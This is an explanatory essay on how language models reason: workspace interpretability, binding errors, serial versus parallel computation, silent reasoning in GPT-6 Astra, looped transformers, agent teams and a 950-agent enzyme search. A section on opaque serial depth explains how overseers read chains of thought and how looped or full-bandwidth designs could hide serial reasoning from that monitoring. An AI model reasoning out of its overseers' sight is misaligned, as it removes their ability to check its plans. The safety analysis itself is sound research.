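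Dehaene and Naccache also want to know whether the J-space represents a model's confidence and its mistakes. In an early hint that it does, the word "damn" appeared in the lens when a model was told to suppress a thought and failed.

### Checks by other researchers

Anthropic studied its own models, whose weights outsiders can't inspect, so independent work has used open models. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* reports a successful replication of the core claims on Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 27B. The review accepts that models have a kind of working memory for intermediate results and that the lens gives useful access to it. It expresses less confidence in the finer details, such as the capacity figures, and warns that it is easy to read too much into explanations devised after seeing the results. That caution suits the evidence, because many designs would have somewhere to keep intermediate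 results and only some of them would deserve comparison with human attention.

*JLence*, a software project, rebuilt the lens from Anthropic's description and ran it on four small models from Alibaba and Google. In its checks, the Jacobian matched a separate calculation to within about 1% or 2%. This supports the method's arithmetic but gives little guidance on how to interpret the readings. An attempt on GPT-2, a much smaller model from 2019, failed. Perhaps models that small don't develop a J-space, or perhaps the lens works badly on them. Gurnee and colleagues say they don't know how the structure depends on a model's size.

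In a forum comment, Viswanath describes an experiment in which he planted concepts inside or outside the J-space of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The model denied noticing the concepts planted outside, yet they still affected its behaviour. If this result holds up, the J-space is a bottleneck for what a model can report, but information can influence the model's behaviour without passing through it.

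These experiments do not settle whether models have experiences, and Gurnee and colleagues take no position on the question. *J-Space*, an independent explainer, likewise says the results show neither that Claude has subjective experiences nor that it lacks them.

### Mixing up the objects in a picture

Tests of behaviour give a different kind of evidence about human-like limits. A picture of a red square and a blue circle contains the same colours and shapes as a picture of a blue square and a red circle. To tell them apart, a viewer has to know which colour goes with which shape, and psychologists call this the *binding problem*. It gets harder quickly. If a system registers five colours and five shapes but not how they go together, the number of possible pairings is

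$$5! = 5 \times 4 \times 3 \times 2 \times 1 = 120.$$

People are thought to solve the problem by attending to one object at a time. When a picture appears too briefly for that, they make mistakes. Campbell, Rane and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models*, found similar mistakes in models that process both images and text. These models could describe complicated scenes but failed at counting and locating several objects, which people do almost perfectly. Campbell and colleagues attribute these failures to the models using the same internal resources for all the objects at once, which makes the objects' features interfere with each other.

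*Formalizing the Binding Problem* (2026) reports that vision models are still considerably worse at binding than the brain, especially when objects are crowded together or share features. It also reports that the single vector many vision models use to summarise a whole image contained less than half of the information about which features belonged together. Neither result comes from tests of the leading systems of late 2026. GPT-5 scored much better on the hidden-token task when it had a text description of the boxes, which is consistent with a weakness of this kind but could have other causes.

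Binding errors seem to be evidence against a human-like bottleneck in models. Campbell and colleagues argue that models make these errors because they process all the objects together, whereas people avoid them by handling objects one at a time. A limit on how many things a system selects at once can protect it from confusing them.

The remedies fit this account. *Visual Structures Helps Visual Reasoning* (2025) reduced binding errors by drawing horizontal lines across the image and adding an instruction to the prompt. Haputhanthri and Campbell (2026), in *Binding Visual Features Point by Point*, trained models to write down the coordinates of each object in turn. This eliminated the binding errors in their tests and helped the models handle new combinations of features. The models had to go through the objects one at a time, as people do, but they did so in the text they wrote.

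The Jacobian lens can't yet show whether something similar happens silently. If it lists "red", "blue", "square" and "circle", it doesn't show which colour goes with which shape. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that it treats the workspace as a loose collection of concepts, and that the model may organise them in ways the lens misses. With a version that could read the pairings, researchers could check whether a model binds several objects at one token or spreads them over different tokens, as with the fruit and the calculation.

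## What parallel computation cannot replace

The vision models that listed objects one at a time stopped mixing them up, but they no longer processed everything at once. For some problems, nobody knows how to avoid doing the steps in order, however many processors a machine has. This limit comes from the problem itself, so it applies to both brains and computers.

### Problems without a shortcut

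Imagine a thousand numbered boxes. Each contains a slip with the number of another box, and the task is to start at box 1 and follow 512 slips. One person has to open the boxes in order. A thousand people, one at each box, can do much better. In each round, everybody goes to the box that their own slip names, reads the slip there and copies its number onto their own. After one round every slip points two boxes along its chain, after two rounds four, and after nine rounds

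$$2^9 = 512.$$

The slip in box 1 now gives the answer, so parallel work has replaced 512 steps with nine.

Nobody knows a trick like this for Rule 110, a *cellular automaton*, which is a row of cells that repeatedly produces a new row by a fixed rule. Each cell is 0 or 1. A cell becomes 1 if it or its right-hand neighbour is 1, unless the cell and both its neighbours are all 1. Starting from a single 1, the first six rows are

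$$\begin{array}{c} 000001\\ 000011\\ 000111\\ 001101\\ 011111\\ 110001 \end{array}$$

A thousand workers can fill in a whole row at once, but each row depends on the one above it, so a thousand rows take a thousand rounds. They could skip rows with a lookup table. A cell's state after $k$ rows depends on $2k+1$ cells of the starting row, so the table needs $2^{2k+1}$ entries. Skipping ten rows takes about two million entries, and skipping 100 takes more than $10^{60}$.

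*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) uses a standard definition to separate parallel problems from inherently serial ones. A problem is *parallel* if a circuit of simple logic gates can solve it with a number of gates that grows at most as a power of the input's size $n$, and a number of layers that grows at most as a power of $\log n$. Every other problem is *inherently serial*. Following the slips is parallel by this definition, but predicting Rule 110 is probably inherently serial because it is *P-complete*, meaning that a fast parallel method for it would yield one for every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in a reasonable number of steps.

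P-completeness is much better evidence that a problem can't be solved quickly in parallel than the lack of a known method is. Aaronson's *Bipartite matching is in NC!* describes a 2026 result on pairing up two groups, such as workers and the jobs they can do. Computer scientists had long had a fast parallel method that relied on random choices, but they knew of none that didn't until five researchers found one.

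### Amdahl's law

Most real jobs mix work that can be shared out with work that can't. If a share $p$ of a job can be divided among $n$ processors, the computer engineer Gene Amdahl's law of 1967 gives the greatest possible speed-up:

$$\text{speed-up} = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/n}.$$

Suppose a job takes one processor 100 hours and 95 of them can be shared out. A thousand processors finish that part in under six minutes but still need five hours for the rest, so the speed-up is

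$$\frac{1}{0.05 + 0.00095} \approx 19.6.$$

Adding processors can never make the computation more than 20 times faster. Doubling the speed of each of the thousand processors would halve the time again, which is why Liu and colleagues want hardware designers to increase processors' speed as well as their number.

In 1988 John Gustafson pointed out that people who get more processors usually take on bigger jobs. If the part of a job that can be shared grows to 95,000 hours while the part that must run in sequence stays at five, a thousand processors finish in 100 hours what would take one processor almost 11 years. Amdahl's law therefore limits how soon a particular answer can arrive much more than it limits the total amount of work. It hardly affects a company that has a thousand books to summarise.

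### What one forward pass can do

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, each of which performs many operations in parallel. In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) worked out what this design can compute in a single forward pass. They assume that the number of layers doesn't depend on the input's length, and that the number of bits used to store each value grows only as the logarithm of that length. The second assumption is realistic, since an input of 130,000 tokens would allow about 17 bits per value and many models use 16.

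Under these assumptions, they proved that a transformer can solve only problems in a class called $\mathsf{TC}^0$. These are the problems that a circuit of fixed depth can solve with a manageable number of AND, OR, NOT and majority gates. (A majority gate outputs 1 if most of its inputs are 1.) The class still includes problems such as multiplying long numbers and sorting a list.

Merrill and Sabharwal attribute the limit to parallelism itself. Transformers are designed to let hardware do most of the work at once, and $\mathsf{TC}^0$ roughly describes the work that fits into a fixed number of parallel rounds. They expect a similar limit in any design parallel enough to train at massive scale, which is the trade-off their title refers to.

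To conclude from their theorem that a transformer can't predict Rule 110 in one pass, we also need Rule 110 to lie outside $\mathsf{TC}^0$, which nearly all specialists believe but nobody has proved. Proofs of this kind are extremely hard to find. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* reports that in November 2026 an OpenAI model may have proved that checking a list of $n$ items for duplicates takes at least $n(\log n)^a$ gates, for some positive $a$, though independent specialists still have to confirm the proof. Researchers had been looking for such a result since the early 1970s, and the bound is only slightly more than $n$. Proving that Rule 110 lies outside $\mathsf{TC}^0$ would require showing that circuits of fixed depth need more gates than any power of $n$.

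The theorem also doesn't give a size at which a real model must fail. The copying trick needs more rounds to follow longer chains of slips, so a fixed number of layers probably can't handle every length. But 17 rounds are enough for a chain of 130,000 slips, and large models have dozens of layers, so in principle such a model could follow a chain through its whole input. It would fail on Rule 110 at a much smaller size, because each extra row needs roughly another step unless the model has a gigantic table.

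### What writing adds

A model that writes out Rule 110 cell by cell only has to look up three cells in the row above, apply the rule and write a 0 or a 1 in each pass. It can continue for as many rows as it has room to write. Formally, this takes it beyond $\mathsf{TC}^0$, even though the architecture has not changed. Liu and colleagues point out that the theorem covers only one pass, and that a transformer with a long enough chain of thought can solve inherently serial problems.

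The chain has to be long, though. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) proves that a chain whose length grows only as the logarithm of the input's length adds nothing to $\mathsf{TC}^0$. Suppose that a model may write ten symbols, each 0 or 1. There are only

$$2^{10} = 1{,}024$$

possible chains, so a wide circuit can examine all of them at once and accept the one in which every step is valid. With 1,000 symbols there would be about $10^{301}$ chains, and this method becomes hopeless.

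In practice, even a short chain can help. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{50}$ possible chains of ten tokens. That counts as manageable in the theorem because the number grows only as a power of the input's length, but no computer could check that many chains.

The same proof explains why a model can read serial reasoning in parallel. Checking a step requires only the steps it depends on, and a finished text already contains them. For example, a transformer given a thousand rows of Rule 110 could compare every cell with the three above it in a single pass, even though whatever produced the rows had to compute them in order.

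### The Serial Scaling Hypothesis

Liu and colleagues argue that progress on many important AI tasks requires more sequential steps, and that more parallel computing will not be enough. They illustrate this with Sudoku. Several people could fill in different squares of an easy puzzle independently, but in a hard puzzle each square depends on others. Extra people therefore speed up only the easy puzzles, even though many easy puzzles may take as much total work as one hard one.

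They expect four kinds of problem to be inherently serial: cellular automata, the motion of many interacting bodies, decisions in which each choice affects the next, and mathematical questions. The argument about moving bodies rests on a 1982 design for a computer made of colliding billiard balls. Anyone who could always predict the balls quickly could also predict the result of any program without running it. A video model can face the same problem. If it loses track of a ball that rolls behind a sofa, it has to work through the missing collisions to predict where the ball will come out.

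For the third kind, Liu and colleagues constructed decision problems and proved that computing even an approximately optimal choice is inherently serial. They also note that a math word problem is a network of quantities, each calculated from earlier ones, and that evaluating such networks is P-complete.

Their experimental evidence comes from other researchers. In a test with a simulated humanoid body, a network of eight layers with 256 units each outperformed one of four layers with 4,096 units each. Programs that play the board game Hex got better as they searched further ahead. On four mathematics benchmarks, one long chain of thought beat a majority vote among several shorter ones that used the same total number of tokens.

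The mathematics result is the most relevant to language models, but a majority vote makes poor use of parallel computing because the separate attempts share nothing until the end. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a better way of dividing the work would also do worse. The Hex result is weaker evidence still, because searching further also takes more computing in total.

Liu and colleagues raise two larger objections to their own argument. Inherent seriality describes the hardest cases of a problem as it grows, and most cases that people meet may be easier. A parallel method may also find an approximate answer that is good enough. Both objections apply strongly to school mathematics. A network of a million quantities may need a very long calculation, but a question about buying pens has perhaps five steps, which can fit into a model's layers. The theory is sound, but it can't show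 that a given exam requires written reasoning, so researchers have to test that on actual models.

Doing many steps in a row isn't always enough to make a computation serial in this sense. Diffusion models, which generate most AI images, start with random noise and clean it up over many passes. Liu and colleagues proved that if each pass is within $\mathsf{TC}^0$, the whole process is too, even with infinitely many passes. The error falls roughly in proportion to

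$$\frac{d}{T},$$

where $T$ is the number of passes and $d$ measures the complexity of the output. For an output of fixed complexity, a fixed number of passes is therefore enough. The theorem assumes a well-trained model and does not cover outputs that get more complex as the problem grows.

### How much models do without writing

Researchers can measure silent reasoning by telling a model to answer immediately and checking that it produced no hidden reasoning tokens. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* (CoT stands for chain of thought) reports such tests on GPT-6 Astra and compares the results with earlier ones for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The instructions for the two models differed slightly.

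| Task, answered without written reasoning | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 84% | 97% |
| PhD-level science | 64% | 89% |
| Following a chain of lookups | 63% | 100% |
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
| ARC-AGI-2 puzzles | 1% | 55% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| KenKen, an arithmetic puzzle | 3% | 15% |

These scores count against the broader examples in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*. Liu and colleagues cite the same set of science questions as a case where longer chains of thought keep improving accuracy, but Astra answers most of them without a chain of thought. How much written reasoning a question needs depends on the model as well as the question. Sudoku, which the paper uses to illustrate a serial problem, is still hard for Astra without written reasoning.

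The same tests can be used to estimate a time horizon like METR's, but for immediate answers. GPT-5.5's was three minutes of human working time. Astra's is probably 15 to 40 minutes, and the researchers had forecast only about 30 minutes by the end of the decade. Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the 37 sets of tasks, which left too few hard ones to determine the curve, so its estimate depends heavily on an assumption. The researchers added ten imaginary sets of very long tasks and assumed that Astra would fail them all, which lowered the estimate for short answers from two and a half hours to about 19 minutes. The scores in the table don't depend on this assumption, so they are better evidence of the jump.

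A half-hour horizon also doesn't mean half an hour of silent serial thought, because people spend much of their time on work that a transformer can do in parallel, such as reading. The horizons that the researchers could estimate for individual sets of short-answer tasks ranged from 15 seconds for KenKen to 2.6 hours for spotting sabotage in an AI agent's actions. The perfect score on chains of up to ten lookups doesn't necessarily show that the model did ten steps in sequence. If it can see the whole table, the copying trick would cover ten links in about four rounds.

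Another result suggests that depth is only part of what limits silent reasoning. When the researchers put the numbers from 1 to 500 after each question, Astra's score on competition mathematics rose by about 12 points. The numbers add only width, because they give the model more token positions to work in but no extra layers or written results to build on. Such filler made little difference on most of the other tasks.

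In *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning without...*, Subramani used invented questions that are harder to solve in parallel because each fact determines which fact to look up next. One group of questions involved a city whose airport is named after an inventor. They asked which chemical element's atomic number equals the number of letters in the inventor's surname, and differed in how they identified the city.

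| How the question identified the city | Astra | Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| The capital farthest downstream on the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, on the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, on the longest river through Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

Astra almost certainly knows where Einstein was born, so the extra link itself probably caused the fall from 62% to 20%. Subramani estimates that Astra can manage four or five links when some of the facts are fairly rare, and Sol two or three. The study was informal, with 24 questions and at least 20 attempts at each, but the gap between the models is far too large to be chance. Subramani also notes that a person who knew the facts would need less than two minutes to answer the questions Astra got wrong.

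### Models that loop internally

Astra's design may be one reason for its improvement. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model...*, reports that part of Astra is a *looped transformer*. Such a model passes its vectors through the same block of layers several times before it produces a token, and it writes nothing between loops. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* explains that a 32-layer model that loops twice has the serial depth of a 64-layer model.

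Safety researchers were alarmed because companies read chains of thought to see what their models are planning. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) defines a model's *opaque serial depth* as the longest computation it can do without such readable steps. In an ordinary transformer, this depth is proportional to the number of layers, so any longer serial reasoning has to pass through the text.

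Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, propose a more specific rule for which steps count as readable. The rule is fairly permissive, since an ordinary chain of thought counts as readable even if later training makes it hard to follow. They find that, by this measure, the opaque serial depth of openly available models has grown slowly in recent years. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) applies the measure to a diffusion model that writes text and concludes that the model keeps most of the transparency of an ordinary chain of thought.

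According to Pachocki, the depth of OpenAI's current models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Formally, little has changed, because a fixed number of loops still gives a fixed depth, which keeps the model in $\mathsf{TC}^0$. The limit would lift only if the number of loops grew with the problem, and published looped models have not moved in that direction. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* lists Huginn, which its developers trained with up to 32 loops, Ouro with four, and Loopie, the largest, with two. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about how language models work, considers the looping in Astra a tiny tweak and reports that two passes were best for another model, Nanbeige 4.2, with barely any gain from more.

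Subramani suspects that a few loops could still matter a great deal. For example, an ordinary model might store facts about airports in its lower layers but identify the city in the question only in its upper layers, after it has passed the layers it needs. A second loop would send a full vector from the upper layers back through the lower ones, and that vector holds far more information than a written token.

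OpenAI's explanation is that Astra is simply more intelligent. Subramani fairly objects that this doesn't identify a mechanism, but the objection doesn't show that the loops are responsible. A better-trained model might also keep useful facts in more of its layers. The obvious test is to vary the number of loops in one model and count the links it can follow.

A modest increase in depth might explain much of the change by itself. In a study of openly available models, the length of task that a model could do silently doubled for every 1.3-fold increase in layers. At that rate, doubling the depth would multiply the horizon by

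$$2^{\,\ln 2/\ln 1.3} \approx 6.2,$$

which would turn GPT-5.5's three minutes into about 19. This is only a rough guide. OpenAI has not said how the two models' depths compare, deeper models often differ from shallower ones in other ways, and a loop may add less than new layers would.

### Wide reading, serial reasoning

Within one forward pass, a language model does many computations in parallel and few in sequence, but it writes one token at a time. It therefore has a serial bottleneck in long reasoning, though not in reading. *LongCoT*, a benchmark of 2,500 problems, has short answers that take tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens of interdependent steps to reach. At 100 tokens a second, a 100,000-token chain takes nearly 17 minutes. A thousand copies of the model could work on a thousand such problems in that time, but they could not finish one of them in a second.

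Astra is the strongest counterexample so far. It solves most of a set of competition problems without writing out its reasoning, so "shallow" computation can involve more than one or two simple steps. Companies also have a reason to improve this silent reasoning further, because it saves computing. Inc. Russia reports that OpenAI found a small model with a long chain of thought can sometimes match a larger model with a short one, but needs more computing to do so.

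Astra's results extend what a model can do without written reasoning, but its accuracy still collapses after a few steps that depend on each other, and it fails most Sudoku puzzles unless it can write. The word "long" in the summary has to be relative to the model, since a question that took GPT-5.5 a page of reasoning may take Astra none.

The summary would be even less accurate for the design in *Full-bandwidth transformer* (2026), which feeds the top layer's vector at one token into the bottom layer at the next, alongside the written token. The model can then carry a line of thought through a whole answer without putting it into words, and Sheffield and colleagues warn that scaled-up versions could have a far greater opaque serial depth. Such a model would no longer need to write in order to reason serially, but it would still have to take the steps in order, because each step needs the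 vector from the one before. If it used the same feedback while reading, it would also have to process a novel one token at a time.

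## What more compute and more copies add

A thousand copies of a model can't speed up a calculation in which every step depends on the one before, but much useful work can be done at least partly in parallel. Researchers can measure how much extra resources help by plotting performance against resources. The shape of the curve depends on how the operator uses them. A million tokens could go to one long chain of thought, to 100 separate attempts of 10,000 tokens each, or to a team of ten copies that send one another messages. The same model can have a different curve for each method on the same task, so the claim that a system "scales well" means little unless we know which curve it refers to.

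Longer reasoning helps most when a problem has many dependent steps. But it takes time, and mistakes accumulate with every step. When the model doesn't catch its own mistakes, the operator's simplest fix is to start over.

### Independent attempts

Suppose that a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt and that the attempts are independent. One attempt fails with probability $1-p$, and all of $k$ attempts fail with probability $(1-p)^k$. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

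$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

With a 1% chance per attempt, 100 attempts give

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%,$$

and 300 give about 95%. When $p$ is small, a 95% chance takes roughly $3/p$ attempts.

The formula also shows why starting again is a poor substitute for reliable reasoning. At 99% reliability per step, a 100-step chain has no mistakes in about 37% of attempts, so about seven attempts give a 95% chance of at least one perfect chain. A 500-step chain needs about 450 attempts for the same chance. Checking each step as it comes, where possible, takes much less compute because a mistake then means redoing one step instead of the whole chain.

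Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, did the best-known early study of repeated attempts. The title refers to the monkeys who would eventually type any given text by hitting keys at random. Brown and colleagues measured *coverage*, the share of problems that at least one attempt solves. They made $N$ attempts at each problem, counted the $C$ correct ones, and worked out how often a random batch of $k$ attempts would include a correct one:

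$$1 - \binom{N-C}{k} \Big/ \binom{N}{k}.$$

For example, if two of ten attempts are correct, 56 of the 120 possible batches of three contain no correct attempt, so the estimated chance of at least one correct answer in three attempts is 53%.

On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real faults in software projects, coverage for an open model from DeepSeek rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250. The best system of the time solved 43% in one attempt. Repetition could also be cheaper. Five attempts per fault with the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% of the faults for $10.80 in total, while single attempts with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7% for $51. These models are long out of date, but the shape of the curves is still informative.

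### Why real curves flatten

If every fault in SWE-bench Lite had been equally hard for the DeepSeek model, ten attempts would have solved 82% of them, and 250 would have solved practically all. The real figure was 56% because an average of 15.9% can include some problems that the model nearly always solves and others that it almost never does. For $m$ problems with different chances $p_i$, coverage is the average

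$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\big[1-(1-p_i)^k\big].$$

If half the problems have a 2% chance of being solved per attempt and the rest have none, the average chance is still 1%, but 300 attempts at each problem solve only 50% of them, compared with 95% if every problem had a 1% chance. Early attempts solve the easier problems, so later attempts are mostly at problems where they are unlikely to succeed.

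Brown and colleagues found that for most tasks a simple curve described the relationship well:

$$\text{coverage} \approx e^{\,a k^{b}},$$

where $a$ and $b$ are negative numbers that differ between tasks and models. A curve of this form through the two SWE-bench figures has $a \approx -1.84$ and $b \approx -0.21$. If it held well beyond the data, reaching 90% would take nearly 900,000 attempts. Some problems may have no chance at all. Several models from the Pythia family, which had probably seen little code in training, solved none of a set of programming problems in 10,000 attempts each.

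METR's tests of GPT-5 show the same unevenness. On about a third of the tasks of about two hours, all six of the model's attempts succeeded. If the model had a 50% chance of success on every attempt, that would have happened on only one task in 64.

Higher coverage is also useful only if someone can recognise the correct answer. A test program can usually do this for software and a proof checker for formal proofs, but many tasks have nothing equivalent. On competition mathematics without a checker, coverage for a small Llama model rose from 82.9% with 100 attempts to 98.4% with 10,000. When Brown and colleagues chose one answer by majority vote or with a second model trained to score answers, the best improvement in accuracy over the same range was only from 40.5% to 41.4%.

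A slightly unreliable checker can spoil a large search too. Suppose one attempt in 1,000 is right, and the checker accepts every right answer along with 1% of the wrong ones. In 10,000 attempts, it will accept about 10 right answers and 100 wrong ones, so an accepted answer has only about a 1 in 11 chance of being right.

Voting fails for a different reason. It removes only random mistakes, and copies of a model also make systematic ones because they have the same weights. If a model gives the right answer in 30% of attempts and the same wrong answer in 40%, a vote among ten attempts may go either way, but a vote among 10,000 will almost certainly pick the wrong answer.

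### Teams of agents

Copies can also cooperate. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) is the most careful comparison so far of teams with single agents. An *agent* here is a language model that works in steps, using tools such as web search and reacting to the results. The study tested up to nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks. Each model worked alone and in four kinds of team, which made 260 combinations. In an independent team, the agents work separately and a final step joins their results without comparing them. A centralised team has a coordinator that assigns and checks work. In a decentralised team, the agents discuss the task with each other, and a hybrid team has both a coordinator and some direct discussion.

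Earlier comparisons varied the instructions, tools or amount of computing along with the arrangement of agents, which made the effect of teamwork hard to isolate. Kim and colleagues kept the tools, instructions and total number of steps the same, so each member of a team got fewer steps than an agent working alone. The table shows the single agents' average success rate and the relative change in that rate for two of the four kinds of team.

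| Task | Single agent | Independent team | Centralised team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +57% | +81% |
| Web research | 32% | −35% | 0% |
| Office tasks with many tools | 63% | −11% | −1% |
| Fixing software faults | 52% | −15% | −3% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | +2% | −19% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | −70% | −50% |

Averaged over all tasks and teams, the change was −0.3%, which hides nearly everything of interest.

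Records of individual runs help explain the extremes. A question about a merger divides easily, so one agent can read regulatory news while another reads company filings and a third looks at operations. A single agent with the same budget went through these sources in turn and covered each too thinly. But to make a wall in Minecraft, an agent looks up the recipe, puts the stone on the grid and crafts the wall. Centralised teams assigned one agent to the recipe and another to the inventory, which every agent could already see, and only the third agent did necessary work. The other kinds of team also did worse than single agents at planning, by at least 39%.

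The financial and planning tasks scored almost the same on the study's measure of complexity, 0.41 and 0.42, but differed in whether an agent could do one part without waiting for another. Amdahl's law predicts smaller gains from a team when less of the work can be done in parallel, but it doesn't predict a loss. For teams whose agents communicate, Kim and colleagues attribute the losses to communication overhead. A single agent has its whole history in its input, while these agents have to compress what they know into messages, which uses up part of their budget. Independent teams avoid this overhead but do even worse at planning and web research. Kim and colleagues attribute this to agents repeating one another's mistakes, with no chance to correct them because they work in isolation. They estimate that teams needed between 1.6 and 6.2 times as many tokens as a single agent to reach the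 same performance.

They also report that teams tend to do harm once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. The evidence for this threshold is weaker. Single agents score above it on the planning task, where teams lose the most, but those losses could instead come from the task having steps that depend on earlier ones. On office tasks, where single agents succeeded 63% of the time, decentralised teams still gained 6%. Luck can also raise a single agent's score and make any team look worse in comparison, and on two of the benchmarks each score came from only 20 tasks.

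The study's most alarming figure is that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times. That figure comes from an analysis of the tokens in the agents' working records, not from a count of failed tasks. Independent teams failed on 63.0% of tasks and single agents on 53.4%, a ratio of about 1.2. Nothing in these teams picked out the best answer, so we can't infer much from their poor results about repeated attempts with a good checker.

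Kim and colleagues built a statistical model that picked the best arrangement for 87% of the combinations they had held back. Its predictions of success rates were much less accurate, explaining about 37% of the variation. A simpler version that used only the AI model's ability, the number of tools and the number of agents explained 36%. The detailed measures of coordination therefore added little to these predictions, although they may help explain why particular teams fail.

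These teams had at most four agents. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) examined larger teams that built web applications. The title refers to a 1975 book by the software engineer Fred Brooks, who argued that adding people to a late software project makes it later. One reason is that $n$ people form

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

pairs who may need to talk, which makes 28 pairs for eight people and 120 for 16. In the web study, tokens per agent were lowest at about eight agents and rose after that.

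That result is easy to misread as the best size for a team. Suppose that a project takes 64,000 tokens of work however many agents share it, plus 10,000 for each agent to read the instructions and 1,000 times $n^2$ for coordination. The cost per agent, in thousands of tokens, is then

$$\frac{64}{n} + 10 + n,$$

which is 30 for four agents, 26 for eight and 30 again for 16. But the total cost is 120 for four agents, 208 for eight and 480 for 16, so the project gets more expensive with every agent. Whether eight agents are worth the expense depends on how much sooner they finish and how good the result is, and tokens per agent measure neither.

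### A search by 950 agents

In September 2026 Anthropic used far more copies on one task than any of these studies did. Anthropic announced in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) that its agents had found an unfamiliar system in the DNA of viruses that infect bacteria, "with only high-level direction from our scientists". CRISPR is a bacterial defence system that biologists first noticed as an odd pattern of repeated DNA and later turned into a gene-editing tool.

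The agents searched for new reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues write in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* that ordinary search software sorts genes by features chosen in advance, so it misses oddities that nobody thought to include. Human experts can notice such oddities but can't read billions of sequences. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reports that the agents found more than 200,000 genes for the enzyme, then narrowed them to about 3,500 candidates and finally to 20 for close study.

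SMARTmania's *Claude prošel miliardy genetických záznamů a našel ve virech něco* reports that the discovery came from a 21-hour run in which about 950 agents running Claude Mythos 5 used over 210 million tokens, or roughly 220,000 each. A supervising agent sent another to examine the DNA in front of an unusual group of these genes. That agent loaded the DNA as plain text and noticed a short motif recurring at regular distances, although its instructions had not mentioned repeats. It counted the repeats, measured the gaps, compared the pattern with known systems and wrote a report for the scientists.

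This task suits many copies because an agent can examine one candidate without waiting for the results on another. Anthropic's researchers ran the whole search ten more times, and the agents found the same family of enzymes almost every time. But they missed the repeats in all ten searches because they never loaded the DNA in front of the genes. When researchers put that DNA directly into the input, the most capable models recognised the pattern in at least 90% of trials.

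The chance of the discovery is therefore a product of two chances:

$$P(\text{discovery}) = P(\text{look}) \times P(\text{recognise} \mid \text{look}).$$

The second factor is at least 0.9. The first was very small for any one agent, since hundreds of agents could work for hours without any of them looking in the right place. Ten reruns of the whole search all failed, which puts the chance of discovery per search below about 26%, with 95% confidence. Counting the original search would bias this estimate, because nobody would have rerun it if it had found nothing. If each search had a 10% chance of success, it would take about 28 searches to have a 95% chance of at least one discovery. Telling the agents to read the DNA beside each gene would probably have helped more than adding thousands of agents.

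### Who found it first

Within days, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his group had been studying the same systems for years. In Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, he calls Anthropic's result "essentially the same finding" as his unpublished work. He had used Claude extensively and shared drafts of his dissertation with it. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that he first came across the enzymes in 2022 and that his group recognised the repeats more than a year before the announcement. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer in San Francisco, confirmed that many in the field knew about the systems.

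Anthropic replied that it knew of no published description, that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations, and that its biologists could not access them. According to NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?*, the company accepts that earlier researchers found the enzyme and claims only to have recognised the repeats beside it.

Mestre does not accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking his work. He thinks it more plausible that the search involved more prior knowledge and human direction than the phrase "autonomous discovery" suggests. Some facts support him. Anthropic's scientists gave the agents five examples of the enzyme and did not describe their exact prompts. Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, points out that four of the paper's six authors are senior molecular biologists. People who know the field chose the enzyme family and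 the database, which made a discovery much more likely.

The reruns are weak evidence that the model had not seen Mestre's drafts in training. Training on the drafts would have given it a reason to look for the repeats, but no agent looked for them in ten further searches. So Claude probably found a real pattern that it had not read about, though others had found it first. Nobody yet knows what the system does. Finkelstein describes such agents as able to follow a very large number of unproductive paths quickly, and good at this when experts direct them, which fits the evidence well.

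### Exchanging weights

The 950 agents shared their findings much as people do, by writing reports. Copies of a model can also share what they learn in a way that people can't. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton has argued since 2023 that this gives digital minds a great advantage over biological ones.

His argument rests on how developers train large models. They give many copies of a model different pieces of text. Each copy works out its own gradient $g_i$, which shows how its error would change with each weight. The copies then average their gradients and all make the same update:

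$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \frac{\alpha}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i,$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights, $n$ is the number of copies and $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. Suppose that one weight is 0.50 and that the texts read by three copies call for changes of +0.03, −0.01 and +0.04. Every copy changes the weight by the average, +0.02, and ends up at 0.52. Because the average of the gradients is the gradient of the average error, the result is the same as if one model had read all the text before making the update.

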